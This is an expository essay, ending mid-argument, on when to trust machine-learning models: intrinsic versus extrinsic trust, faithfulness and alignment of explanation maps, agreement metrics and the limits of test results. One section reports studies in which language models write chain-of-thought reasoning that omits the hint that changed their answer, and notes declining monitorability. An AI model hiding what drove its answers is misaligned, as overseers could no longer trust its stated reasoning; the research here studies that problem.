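# When a model must reason like a human to be trusted, and when performance is enough

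## Two grounds for trusting a model

Machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer, now recognise objects in pictures, read medical scans and score loan applications. The people who act on the results can seldom follow the calculations behind them. They may still trust a model because its way of deciding looks right to them, as far as they can observe it, or because its results have proved good. Usually both grounds lead to the same judgement. Sometimes, though, a model gives good answers in a way that seems odd, and somebody has to judge whether the good answers are enough.

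In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) describe two networks that did not decide as a person would. One distinguished stop signs from other traffic signs by their outline, where a person would look for the word STOP. The other correctly classified a scan from a patient with COVID-19, although the parts of the image that most influenced its decision did not include the region that showed the disease. AlRegib and Prabhushankar leave open whether machine and human grounds must agree in every application, but they say that in safety-critical medical uses someone has to analyse and understand the discrepancy.

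### How a classifier decides, and how people inspect it

Both networks are classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a set of classes. Each network is a long chain of calculations containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. It turns a picture $x$ into $N$ scores, one for each possible class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction, $P$.

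Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like. Engineers collect pictures with known labels, run them through the network and compute a loss $J$, a number that grows as the output departs from the true label $y$. The gradient of the loss shows how it would respond to a small change in each parameter, and the training program moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\partial J(P,y)}{\partial \theta}$$

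In practice, the program multiplies the gradient by a small step size and repeats the update many times over many pictures. Any feature that helps lower the loss can end up in the parameters, whether it is the lettering on a sign, its outline or something in the background. A network of this kind also assigns every picture to one of its $N$ classes, so it suits a closed set, a fixed list of classes expected to cover every input.

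Engineers test the network on labelled pictures that they set aside before training. The share it classifies correctly is its accuracy on held-out cases. The pictures have to be new to the network because it can score well on its training pictures just by fitting their peculiarities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, networks long ago passed human accuracy of 94.9 percent on a lenient version of this test, which counts an answer as right if the true label is among the five best guesses. Held-out accuracy measures outcomes on cases like the held-out ones, and two networks can reach the same accuracy using quite different features.

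Explanation maps, also called saliency maps, are one means of finding out which features a network used. An explanation map is a picture marking the parts of an image that counted most in the decision. A common method, Grad-CAM, works on a late stage of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids $A_k$, each recording where some kind of pattern occurred. The method computes how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on each grid and averages the result into a single weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds the grids up by weight and sets negative values to zero:

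$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

Laid over the original image, $M$ is a heat map of the places that favoured the class.

A heat map shows where in an image the network found its evidence, but the viewer has to infer which features there mattered. AlRegib and Prabhushankar use a photograph of a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The map for "spoonbill" covers the head and body, and a viewer infers that the flat beak and the round pink body mattered. But flamingos have the same colour and body shape, so the map doesn't explain why the network chose spoonbill over flamingo. That takes a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this class rather than that one?" The method replaces the class score with a loss computed between the predicted class and the rival class, and otherwise proceeds as before. When the rival is "flamingo", it marks the spoonbill's neck, which lacks the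 flamingo's S-curve, and when the rival is "fox", it marks the whole bird. A contrastive question of this sort revealed the traffic-sign network's use of outlines, which the ordinary heat map had not.

All these maps come from a separate calculation that runs after the decision, on a network that was not trained to produce explanations. A map may therefore be an accurate or inaccurate account of what the network did. Researchers call this accuracy faithfulness, and a viewer can find an unfaithful map entirely convincing.

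### What it is to trust a model

Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) named the two grounds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" trust in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, after first working out what it means to trust a model. They begin with a simple definition from sociology, in which one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her best interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. The purpose of trust is to anticipate how others will behave, which lets people make plans and work together.

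Trusting a model involves vulnerability, much as trusting a person does. A loan officer who uses a credit-scoring model risks a borrower's default, and an applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate than they deserve. Each can trust the model only if they regard the bad outcome as both unwelcome and possible. Someone who already knows the answer and glances at the model's output is therefore not trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues sorted the seven datasets of ERASER, a benchmark for explaining the decisions of language-processing models, by how much reading each task required and how serious a mistake would be. They thought the question of trust made sense for only two or three of them. Distrust also presupposes risk. It is the belief that the model will fail, which is different from having no opinion about it.

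Some philosophers, following Annette Baier, would say that people rely on a model rather than trust it, because a model, like a stool that collapses, can disappoint its user but not betray them. Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems, rightly or wrongly. The choice of word makes little difference to the choice between the two grounds.

What the person is counting on matters more. Jacovi and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of trust as commitment, hold that all trust in a model concerns a contract, meaning the specific behaviour that the person trusts the model to maintain, such as correct diagnosis or equal treatment. The contract may be a legal document or an unspoken assumption. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) gives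 the example of an air control system, whose collision calculations must be correct and finish within a time limit. A model can fulfil one contract and break another. It can also fulfil what sounds like the same contract in only one setting, as when a medical classifier does well on patients who resemble those in its training data and poorly on patients with rarer features. Philosophers have since built on the idea. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) collects all the contracts for a system into its "trustworthiness profile", and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) brings that notion to the European Union's AI Act.

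A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract, whether or not anyone trusts it. A person trusts the model to the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts vulnerability to its actions. People's trust in a model may therefore not match its trustworthiness.

Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if no change in the model's real ability to keep the contract could affect it. To test this, an experimenter can measure people's trust, then handicap the model, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure their trust again. The size of the shift indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

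Miller, who co-wrote the account, later complained that research on explanations mostly leaves out the middle step. Researchers usually show people an explanation, ask how much they trust the model and count any increase as a success, even though trust should fall if the model is poor. He prefers experiments in which participants get to know two versions of a system, one of them degraded (for instance, by adding random noise), and then choose which to rely on without seeing its answers. Simpler versions of the idea have existed for some time. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants used systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable and were asked how much they trusted what they had used.

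Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Trust can therefore be correct without being warranted, as when someone trusts an excellent model for an irrelevant reason and it never fails her. Warranted trust can also be too high or too low. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) points out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them does not fix the proper level. Suppose a model's accuracy drops from 95 to 60 percent and a user who accepted all its answers now accepts nearly all of them. Her trust has responded to the change, as the test requires, but it is still far too high.

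### Trust from the process and trust from the record

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust in a model. Trust is intrinsic when the model's observable way of deciding matches what the user thinks it should be, and extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour. Doctors can earn trust in either way. Patients may trust one doctor for how she reaches her conclusions, because she supports what she says with respected studies. They may trust another for his record, such as a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school known for its rigorous examinations.

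Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match her prior expectations of acceptable reasoning. An explanation guarantees neither. To understand the true process, she needs a faithful explanation that she can follow, and there may be limits to how often she can get one. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) treats explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that it can fail even with complete knowledge, perfect communication and aligned incentives on both sides.

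The expectations can be modest. Someone using a text classifier may expect only that it ignore the number of commas. Jacovi and colleagues count any expectation as relevant if it helps to uphold the contract, and ignoring commas helps if the contract is correct classification. An explanation can be accurate and easy to follow but still not address the user's expectations.

The doctor who cites studies is a mixed case. Her patient needs to know only that the studies are respectable and agree with her claims. He can check the structure of her reasoning himself, but he relies on other people to judge the quality of the studies, much as the other doctor's patients rely on the name of a medical school. Most real trust in models probably mixes the two grounds in a similar way.

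Extrinsic trust is trust in an evaluation. It requires both a trustworthy model and an evaluation that a model could pass only if it were capable of keeping the contract. The evaluation can take three forms.

A non-expert can rely on an expert's opinion of the model's reasoning or behaviour. The expert need not trust the model in the full sense, because she may have nothing at stake in its decisions, much as a teacher can mark an exam without depending on the pupil's answers. Whether the non-expert should believe her is a question of trust between people. If she formed her opinion by inspecting how the model decides, the non-expert's extrinsic trust rests on her judgement of that process.

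Data from actual use are the most realistic evidence because they come from the cases the model has to handle. However, nobody controls which cases turn up, and the cases can change over time. The right answers may also never become known, so observers may have to rely on a weaker sign of success.

Test sets, which are collections of examples with known answers, are never quite like real use, but their makers can aim them at one particular contract. If a model performs equally well on two large, varied test sets, each drawn from people of a different race, a user has some reason to trust it not to discriminate by race. But the test must measure what the contract requires, which can be hard to arrange. Fairness, for example, has several formal definitions that capture different aspects of it, and no model can satisfy them all.

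Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of evidence justifies trusting a system that nobody can explain. Baron thinks a sound inductive basis can be enough, while Fan holds that opacity makes such systems unfit to be trusted. *AI, Trust and Reliability* (Robertson 2025) sides with Baron.

### Three hard cases

A decision tree reaches a verdict through a series of simple questions, with each answer determining the next question. A layperson can follow every step of a small tree, even one for a task that calls for specialist knowledge, and so meets the condition of understanding the model. But if she has no idea how anyone should perform the task, she has no expectations to compare the steps with, and Jacovi and colleagues conclude that she gains no intrinsic trust. A specialist shown the same tree might immediately trust it or reject it. Intrinsic trust thus depends on the user as much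 as on the model, and a layperson facing an expert task has only extrinsic grounds for trust, however simple the model is. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) describes a mechanic who explains that he hit the hood with a wrench and the car suddenly started. The customer understands this explanation completely, but it gives her good reason to distrust the mechanic and take the car elsewhere.

The next case is a credit model that is right half the time. If its errors are random, nobody can trust its decisions. But suppose they follow a pattern. In an invented example, half the applicants are homeowners and half are tenants, and the model is right about 90 percent of the homeowners and 10 percent of the tenants. Its accuracy is still 50 percent, but a loan officer who learns the pattern can follow the model for homeowners, do the reverse for tenants, and be right 90 percent of the time. Jacovi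 and colleagues infer that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than trusting its general performance.

Ferrario and Loi object that the explanation has not made the algorithm more accurate and has at best improved how a human uses it. On their view, the pair of model and user, the "AI-user dyad", has become more reliable, and the people who might now trust it are outsiders such as patients or, in this case, the applicants. The objection seems right. Jacovi and colleagues do say that explanation can create a capability by revealing useful signals, but that holds only if the model and its explanation count as a single system. The example also gives no special reason to look inside the model, since the officer could find the same pattern by tallying past decisions by group. And a model that works for homeowners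 but not for tenants breaks any contract of equal treatment, however well an officer uses it.

A polished interface can also win a user's trust. A company with a large budget tends to build both a better model and a better-looking screen, so a user who trusts a model because of its screen may even be right about the model. But her trust would stay the same if the model behind the screen got worse, so by the test it is unwarranted. *ClinicalVis* (2018), which Jacovi and colleagues cite as a real example, evaluated a prototype display for patients' electronic records. Clinicians who used it reported more confidence, but their performance did not change significantly. The parallel is loose because the study tested a way of presenting records, not a diagnostic model.

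An explanation can inspire unwarranted trust, as a polished interface can. If a heat map would look just as sensible for a damaged network, the trust it inspires doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, even though the user would sincerely say it does.

### Expected reasoning and human reasoning

By definition, intrinsic trust requires a model to work the way the user expects, which need not be the way a human mind works. People often expect machines to work differently from themselves. A driver assumes that a route planner compares far more routes than she could. A loan applicant may want a credit model to disregard his accent and looks, which a human loan officer would notice. If the model copied the habits of prejudiced loan officers, it would work like a human but not the way he wants.

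Expectations can also change while the model stays the same. Someone may learn that, of the signs the network has to tell apart, only the stop sign has that outline. She may then come to think the outline is a good cue, and the network would meet her expectations without having become any more like her.

This flexibility creates a problem. Jacovi and colleagues write that a model is more trustworthy when its process matches the user's expectations. But they define trustworthiness as the model's capability, which a user's opinions cannot change. A match is evidence of capability only if the expectations are sound. If a man believes that only size matters in judging whether a mole is cancerous, a model that goes by size alone will match his expectations perfectly but perform poorly. His trust may fall when the model is improved by retraining it to consider colour and border as well.

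Their requirement that an expectation help uphold the contract deals with such cases in principle, but someone still has to know which expectations help. For the COVID scan, a clinician's demand that the decision rest on diseased tissue is plausibly one of them. The demand is limited, since it restricts where in the image the evidence may come from but not how the network combines it.

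## What counts as reasoning like a human

People use "reasoning like a human" to mean several different things, and a model can do one without the others. When a model diagnoses COVID from a scan, one clinician might want its evidence to come from the diseased tissue. Another might want it to pick out the same signs of disease as she does, or to give them the same weight.

### Place, features, rule and conclusion

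Suppose a dermatologist judges moles by uneven colour, a ragged border and large size, and calls a mole suspicious if it has at least two of these. A model can match her in four ways. It can use the same part of the photograph, the mole. It can use the same features of the mole. It can combine those features by the same rule. Or it can reach a conclusion that her reasons would support, even if it uses a different method.

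Three models could all classify a large, unevenly coloured mole with a ragged border as suspicious, each in a different way. The first uses the fine texture of the mole's surface, so it relies on the right part of the picture but not on the dermatologist's features. The second uses her features of colour, border and size, but applies a different rule, giving size so much weight that it classifies every large mole as suspicious. It will disagree with her about a large mole that has a smooth border and even colour. The third uses a pen mark that a nurse drew on the skin nearby. It shares nothing with the dermatologist's procedure, although her reasons fully support its conclusion about this mole.

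A model and a person can also use the same feature but find it in different parts of an image. If both lungs on an X-ray show the white patches of pneumonia, a radiologist may point to the patches in the left lung while a model uses those in the right.

The two networks that AlRegib and Prabhushankar described departed from human reasoning in different ways. The traffic-sign network, which went by outline, relied on the same part of the image as a person would, but on different features. The COVID network relied on a different part of the image altogether, though a clinician's reasons would have supported its answer. Because the examples differ in both the kind of departure and the stakes, someone who finds the medical one more worrying may be reacting to either.

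It is hard to verify that a trained network follows the same rule as a person, but engineers can build the rule into a program. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for potentially harmful genetic variants. It applies its tests in sequence, as physicians often do with criteria for inclusion and exclusion, and the first test whose condition a variant meets decides the outcome. In one example, the fourteenth test selected a variant that had met none of the earlier conditions. The fifth test rejects any variant with a frequency of at least 1 percent in a reference database, whatever the later tests would have found. A model that added up the same evidence could let a strong later finding outweigh the frequency, so it would use the same features but a different rule.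 Bouzinier and colleagues also label each piece of evidence by its kind, and a checker stops any rule that uses a prohibited kind. This ensures that the evidence is suitable, but the rule can still be wrong.

### Alignment and faithfulness

With most networks, people can compare their own reasoning only with an explanation of the model's, which may or may not be faithful. Explanation alignment is a separate property: how well the features named in an explanation agree with what people hold to be relevant. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, combined the two properties in all four ways for an experiment on trust. Their example of alignment is a network that detects dogs, and an explanation map for it could be any of the following:

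| | Aligned: the map marks the dog | Unaligned: the map marks the background |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The network used the dog | The network used the background |
| Unfaithful | The network used something else, such as the background | The network used something else, such as the dog |

A map that marks the background gives the viewer a reason to look further, whether the network or the map is at fault. If the map is at fault, the viewer may waste some time or reject a good network. But if the network used the background and the map marks the dog, the viewer has no reason to make a check that would have found a real problem.

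*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. The paper says a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. "Plausible" here means convincing to people, which usually goes with alignment. If the explanation cites earlier convictions but the model relied on the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge will approve a decision she would have rejected had she known its basis. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns of similar harm in medicine, where a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment.

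Aligned but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture, will draw the outline of a dog without using the network. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites edge detectors for this reason, and also points out the opposite mistake. If a network uses the background, a faithful map will look wrong, and researchers who grade maps by how well they match human expectations will give it a low score even though it is accurate.

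Testing faithfulness is harder than testing alignment. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that marks random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by learning to follow the model when the marks looked sensible, even though the marks had no connection with how the model reached its decisions.

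Researchers therefore test explanations against the model. In an erasure test, they delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. This works best if each part contributes independently. A network that can recognise a dog from either its head or its body will keep its answer when the head is deleted, even if the explanation was right to rank the head highly. Han and colleagues instead treat the explanation as a simple model that imitates the network around one input. They make many small variations of that input and count how often the simple model and the network give the same or nearly the same output.

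No explanation is likely to pass every test of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

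### Measuring agreement

Alignment is easier to put into numbers. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare two sets of pixels: $G$, which a human annotator marked as relevant, and $S$, which an explanation method found important to the model. They compute three scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|},\qquad \mathrm{GTC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|},\qquad \mathrm{SC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}$$

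All three scores divide the number of pixels shared by the human region and the model's region by a different total. Intersection over union (IoU) divides it by the number of pixels in either region. Ground truth coverage (GTC) divides it by the number of pixels in the human region, which gives the share of the relevant pixels that the model used. Saliency coverage (SC) divides it by the number of pixels in the model's region, which gives the share of the model's pixels that were relevant.

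Suppose an annotator marks a bird that covers 2,000 pixels. One network relies mainly on the bird's head, and another on most of the bird and a good deal of the water around it:

| Network relies on | Pixels in $S$ | Shared pixels | Pixels in either set | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the head | 1,000 | 800 | 2,200 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Bird and water | 4,000 | 1,600 | 4,400 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

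The two networks look equally human on IoU alone, but the other two scores show that one used a small part of the right region and the other used areas well outside it.

A network can be right or wrong regardless of how closely the image region it relied on matches the one a human annotator marked. In one of Boggust and colleagues' photographs, a network correctly identified an electric locomotive from the tracks around it, although its agreement score was zero. In another, the two regions matched closely, but the network classified a snowplough as a pickup truck.

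The scores also depend on how $G$ and $S$ are chosen. For these photographs, $G$ was a rectangle around the object, but someone who recognises a dog by its face uses a much smaller area. $S$ depends on the explanation method and on the importance cut-off for including a pixel, although Boggust and colleagues found that changing the cut-off had little effect on their results. They treat the faithfulness of the map as a separate matter, so an unfaithful map can score a perfect 1. In images, the scores measure only agreement about location, so the model that judged moles by their texture could also score 1.

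Averaged over many pictures, the scores can nevertheless expose a model that gets the right answers from the wrong part of the input. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures in which the colour matched the digit (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on) and another on pictures with random colours. Both networks classified over 98 percent of the test pictures correctly when the colours matched the digits. But the most important pixel lay on the digit in only 4.8 percent of pictures for the first network, compared with 69.9 percent for the second. For the first network, the square was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but not reliably elsewhere. Its accuracy fell from 99.6 to 46.1 percent when the colours were random.

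Someone could have noticed the difference between the networks without already suspecting the squares. A single score would have been harder to interpret, because even the network that used the digits had an average IoU of only 0.29 with them.

### Checking for critical symptoms

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) tests whether a diagnostic model follows something like the rule clinicians use. Clinicians treat some combinations of symptoms as sufficient for a positive diagnosis. If a patient has one of these combinations, they investigate no further. Otherwise, they gather more evidence. The paper calls such a combination a critical property and checks whether the model also bases its decision on it.

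The method uses abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of a patient's features that guarantee the model's decision, so any other patient with the same values for those features would get the same decision. One patient can have several such sets. Unlike a heat map, an abductive explanation involves no approximation, because it follows logically from how the model turns inputs into decisions.

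The procedure takes the patients with the critical property one at a time. If the model's diagnosis is negative, the model has misclassified the patient. If the diagnosis is positive, a program checks whether any change to the critical symptoms could change it while the patient's other features stay fixed. If not, the other features were enough by themselves, and the program counts the case as misaligned. If so, the diagnosis depended on the critical symptoms, and the program counts the case as aligned.

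This test is very strict. Suppose clinicians treat symptom A as sufficient, and a model makes a positive diagnosis if a patient has A, or has both B and C. For a patient with all three, both {A} and {B, C} are abductive explanations. Since B and C guarantee the diagnosis without A, the case counts as misaligned. Yet the model follows the clinicians' rule perfectly, since it diagnoses every patient with A and only adds a second sufficient condition. Sonna and Grastien recognise this difficulty and propose a relaxed version, in which one abductive explanation containing the critical property is enough. That seems closer to what clinicians mean when they call a symptom sufficient, since a sufficient symptom need not be the only one.

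When the strict test was tried on simple models for breast cancer and heart disease, no model misclassified a critical case. But even the best-aligned breast cancer model passed the test in only about 14 percent of the 180 critical cases. The heart disease models did much better, failing in about 6 to 14 percent of 37 cases.

We can learn little from these results about agreement with clinicians, because no clinician supplied the critical properties. Sonna and Grastien extracted them from the training data by finding combinations of features that occurred only in positive cases, and they note that experts would have to validate such rules. The labels also seem to be reversed. Sonna and Grastien count 357 positive cases among the 569 breast tumours, but *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)* (Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian, 1995), the dataset's documentation, lists 357 benign tumours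 and 212 malignant ones. The supposed critical symptom of cancer therefore appears to be a sign that a tumour is benign. The 165 positive heart cases likewise match the number of patients without heart disease in a common version of that dataset. These problems don't undermine the logic of the method, but a real test of it would need critical symptoms from clinicians.

### Reasons that people construct afterwards

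People are often wrong about why they decided as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them, so their explanations were aligned but unfaithful in the terms used above.

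Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, often after reaching a conclusion by intuition. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) mentions a similar view, that human explanations are stories people put together afterwards to make their actions plausible. If that is right, a model that matches a radiologist's stated reasons may not match how she made the decision. It also seems unfair to demand that a model report its reasoning faithfully when people often fail to.

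The usual reply is that stated reasons are useful even if they did not cause the decision. A radiologist who cites a white patch in the lower left lung makes a claim her colleagues can check on the scan. They can deny that the patch is there or that it indicates pneumonia, or ask why she ignored a similar patch last week. Mercier and Sperber's own theory is compatible with this reply, because they hold that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own.

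The reply is good, but it supports only the demand that good reasons support a conclusion. (Philosophers distinguish these normative reasons from motivating reasons, the ones that actually moved someone.) It gives no argument for making a model use the same part of the scan, the same features or the same rule as the radiologist. Her colleagues also can't predict what she, or a model, will do with the next scan by checking the white patch. For that, they need either a faithful account of how she or the model makes decisions or a record of how those decisions have turned out.

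### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models, the programs behind chatbots, write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" resembles human reasoning far more than a heat map does, but like the shoppers' explanations, it may not be what produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already reached.

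One way to detect unfaithful reasoning is to influence a model's answer and see whether its reasoning mentions the influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave twelve openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, or that it came from a stolen answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 69.7 percent of 10,276 such cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another.

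Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of cases, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5 percent. A different way of classifying the same responses raised the average to 82.6 percent. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39 percent with less explicit hints. The exact rates are thus uncertain, but in every version of the test some of the reasoning left out the hint that had changed the answer.

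In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary questions instead of artificial planted hints. They asked fifteen models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" to the river question in 99 percent of trials, and in the example they print, it reasoned from the two hemispheres. It also incorrectly answered "no" to the reversed question in 63 percent of trials. In the printed example of that answer, it left out the hemispheres and argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who saw only one of these arguments might find it convincing.

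Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one of them and its errors followed a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this measure, between 0.04 and 13 percent of 4,834 pairs were unfaithful, depending on the model. They admit that changing the wording may instead change the facts a model recalls. But they also found signs of this leaning in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which suggests that at least some of the arguments came after the answer.

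*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model settles on its answer. It compares a probe, a small program trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, with a second language model that could read only the reasoning written so far. On questions that mostly required recalling facts, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start, long before the second model could. On graduate-level science questions, both began near chance and improved together, more closely for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS, the other large model. This suggests that written reasoning is more informative when a model needs the steps to reach its answer.

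These measurements cover models from 2024 to early 2026, and later models may be no easier to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Faithfulness matters less when a reader can check the whole argument. If every step of a written proof is valid, the theorem is true however the model arrived at it. An argument for a diagnosis is seldom this complete, because it includes some findings and omits others. A clinician who reads a persuasive case for pneumonia can confirm each finding on the scan and still not know whether the same model would have argued just as persuasively against it.

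## What test results can establish

When a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether to trust it, people can turn to its test results. To conclude from these results that the model will do well on new cases, a user must assume that the labels are correct, the test cases resemble future cases, the world stays the same, and the score measures what she cares about. Any of these assumptions can be false while the score stays high. Jacovi and colleagues list similar conditions for trusting an evaluation.

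### From past cases to future ones

People supply the labels in test sets and sometimes get them wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong across ten test sets. Later audits found more errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation pictures of ImageNet, the collection on which networks passed human accuracy, and judged about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect. A third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, but the original labels named only one. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell apart from it. The annotators confirmed the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

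A model can score well on a test by reproducing errors in its labels. RVL-CDIP is the standard test for sorting document pages into 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports faulty labels on 4,317 of its 40,000 test pages, yet the best reported accuracy is 98.8 percent. A model with that score differs from the labels on only 480 pages, so it must match at least 3,837 of the faulty labels.

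Duplicates may have raised the test scores. About 35 percent of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, and a model can classify those from memory, which it can't do with next year's letters. The other test pages also differ from next year's letters, since nearly all are scans of paper documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, none later than 2006. Larson and Leach collected 1,002 documents of the same kinds from other sources, most of them newer and created on computers. Models that used only the image of the page lost 16 to 28 points of accuracy on these documents, while models that used the text lost 3 or 4. Such a difference between test cases and cases in use is called a distribution shift, and it also occurs when a traffic-sign classifier is used in another country. Users may also submit documents that fit none of the 16 categories, such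 as sheet music. A model built for a closed set of categories assigns them one anyway, and the image-only models' confidence was a poor guide to which documents to set aside.

A test that matches current use perfectly can still go out of date. Offices replace paper with digital files, hospitals buy new scanners, and engineers change the software around a model. Larson and Leach report that LayoutLMv2, a document model, scored 88.7 percent on the RVL-CDIP benchmark when they extracted the text with Tesseract. Its developers had reported 95.3 percent for the same model on the same pages, using Microsoft software to extract the text. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes tying test evidence to a configured system (the model with its tools, data and safeguards) and giving the evidence an expiry date. If a component changed, only the evidence that depended on it would lapse. The proposal makes sense,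 but nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

Finally, accuracy counts every mistake equally, and users seldom do. Srivastava separates three quantities that together give the expected loss from failures:

$$E[L] = P(F)\,P(H\mid F)\,E[S\mid H,F]$$

Here $F$ is a failure, $H$ is harm that follows from it despite any safeguards, and $S$ is the severity of the harm. Suppose one model wrongly rejects 2 percent of loan applications, but a clerk catches nine out of ten of these errors. Another wrongly rejects only 1 percent, but nobody checks its decisions. The first model harms 0.2 percent of applicants and the second harms 1 percent, so the more accurate model harms five times as many applicants. The formula leaves out harm that involves no failure, as when someone misuses a model that works as intended.

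### How much a clean record shows

Even if all four premises hold, a test contains a limited number of cases. If a model fails at rate $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of $n$ cases in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

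The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would finish without a failure less than one time in twenty. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without serious complications. They applied it to published series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no major blood-vessel injury had led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

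The rule works only if the cases are independent. Three thousand video frames from ten car journeys provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate encounters, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Whether the bound is low enough also depends on how much the model will be used. A model that fails in 0.1 percent of cases will fail about 1,000 times in a million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean test should change someone's mind. Suppose she is unsure whether a model fails at a high rate $p_u$ or at an acceptable rate $p_s$. A clean run of $n$ independent trials multiplies the odds in favour of the high rate by

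$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

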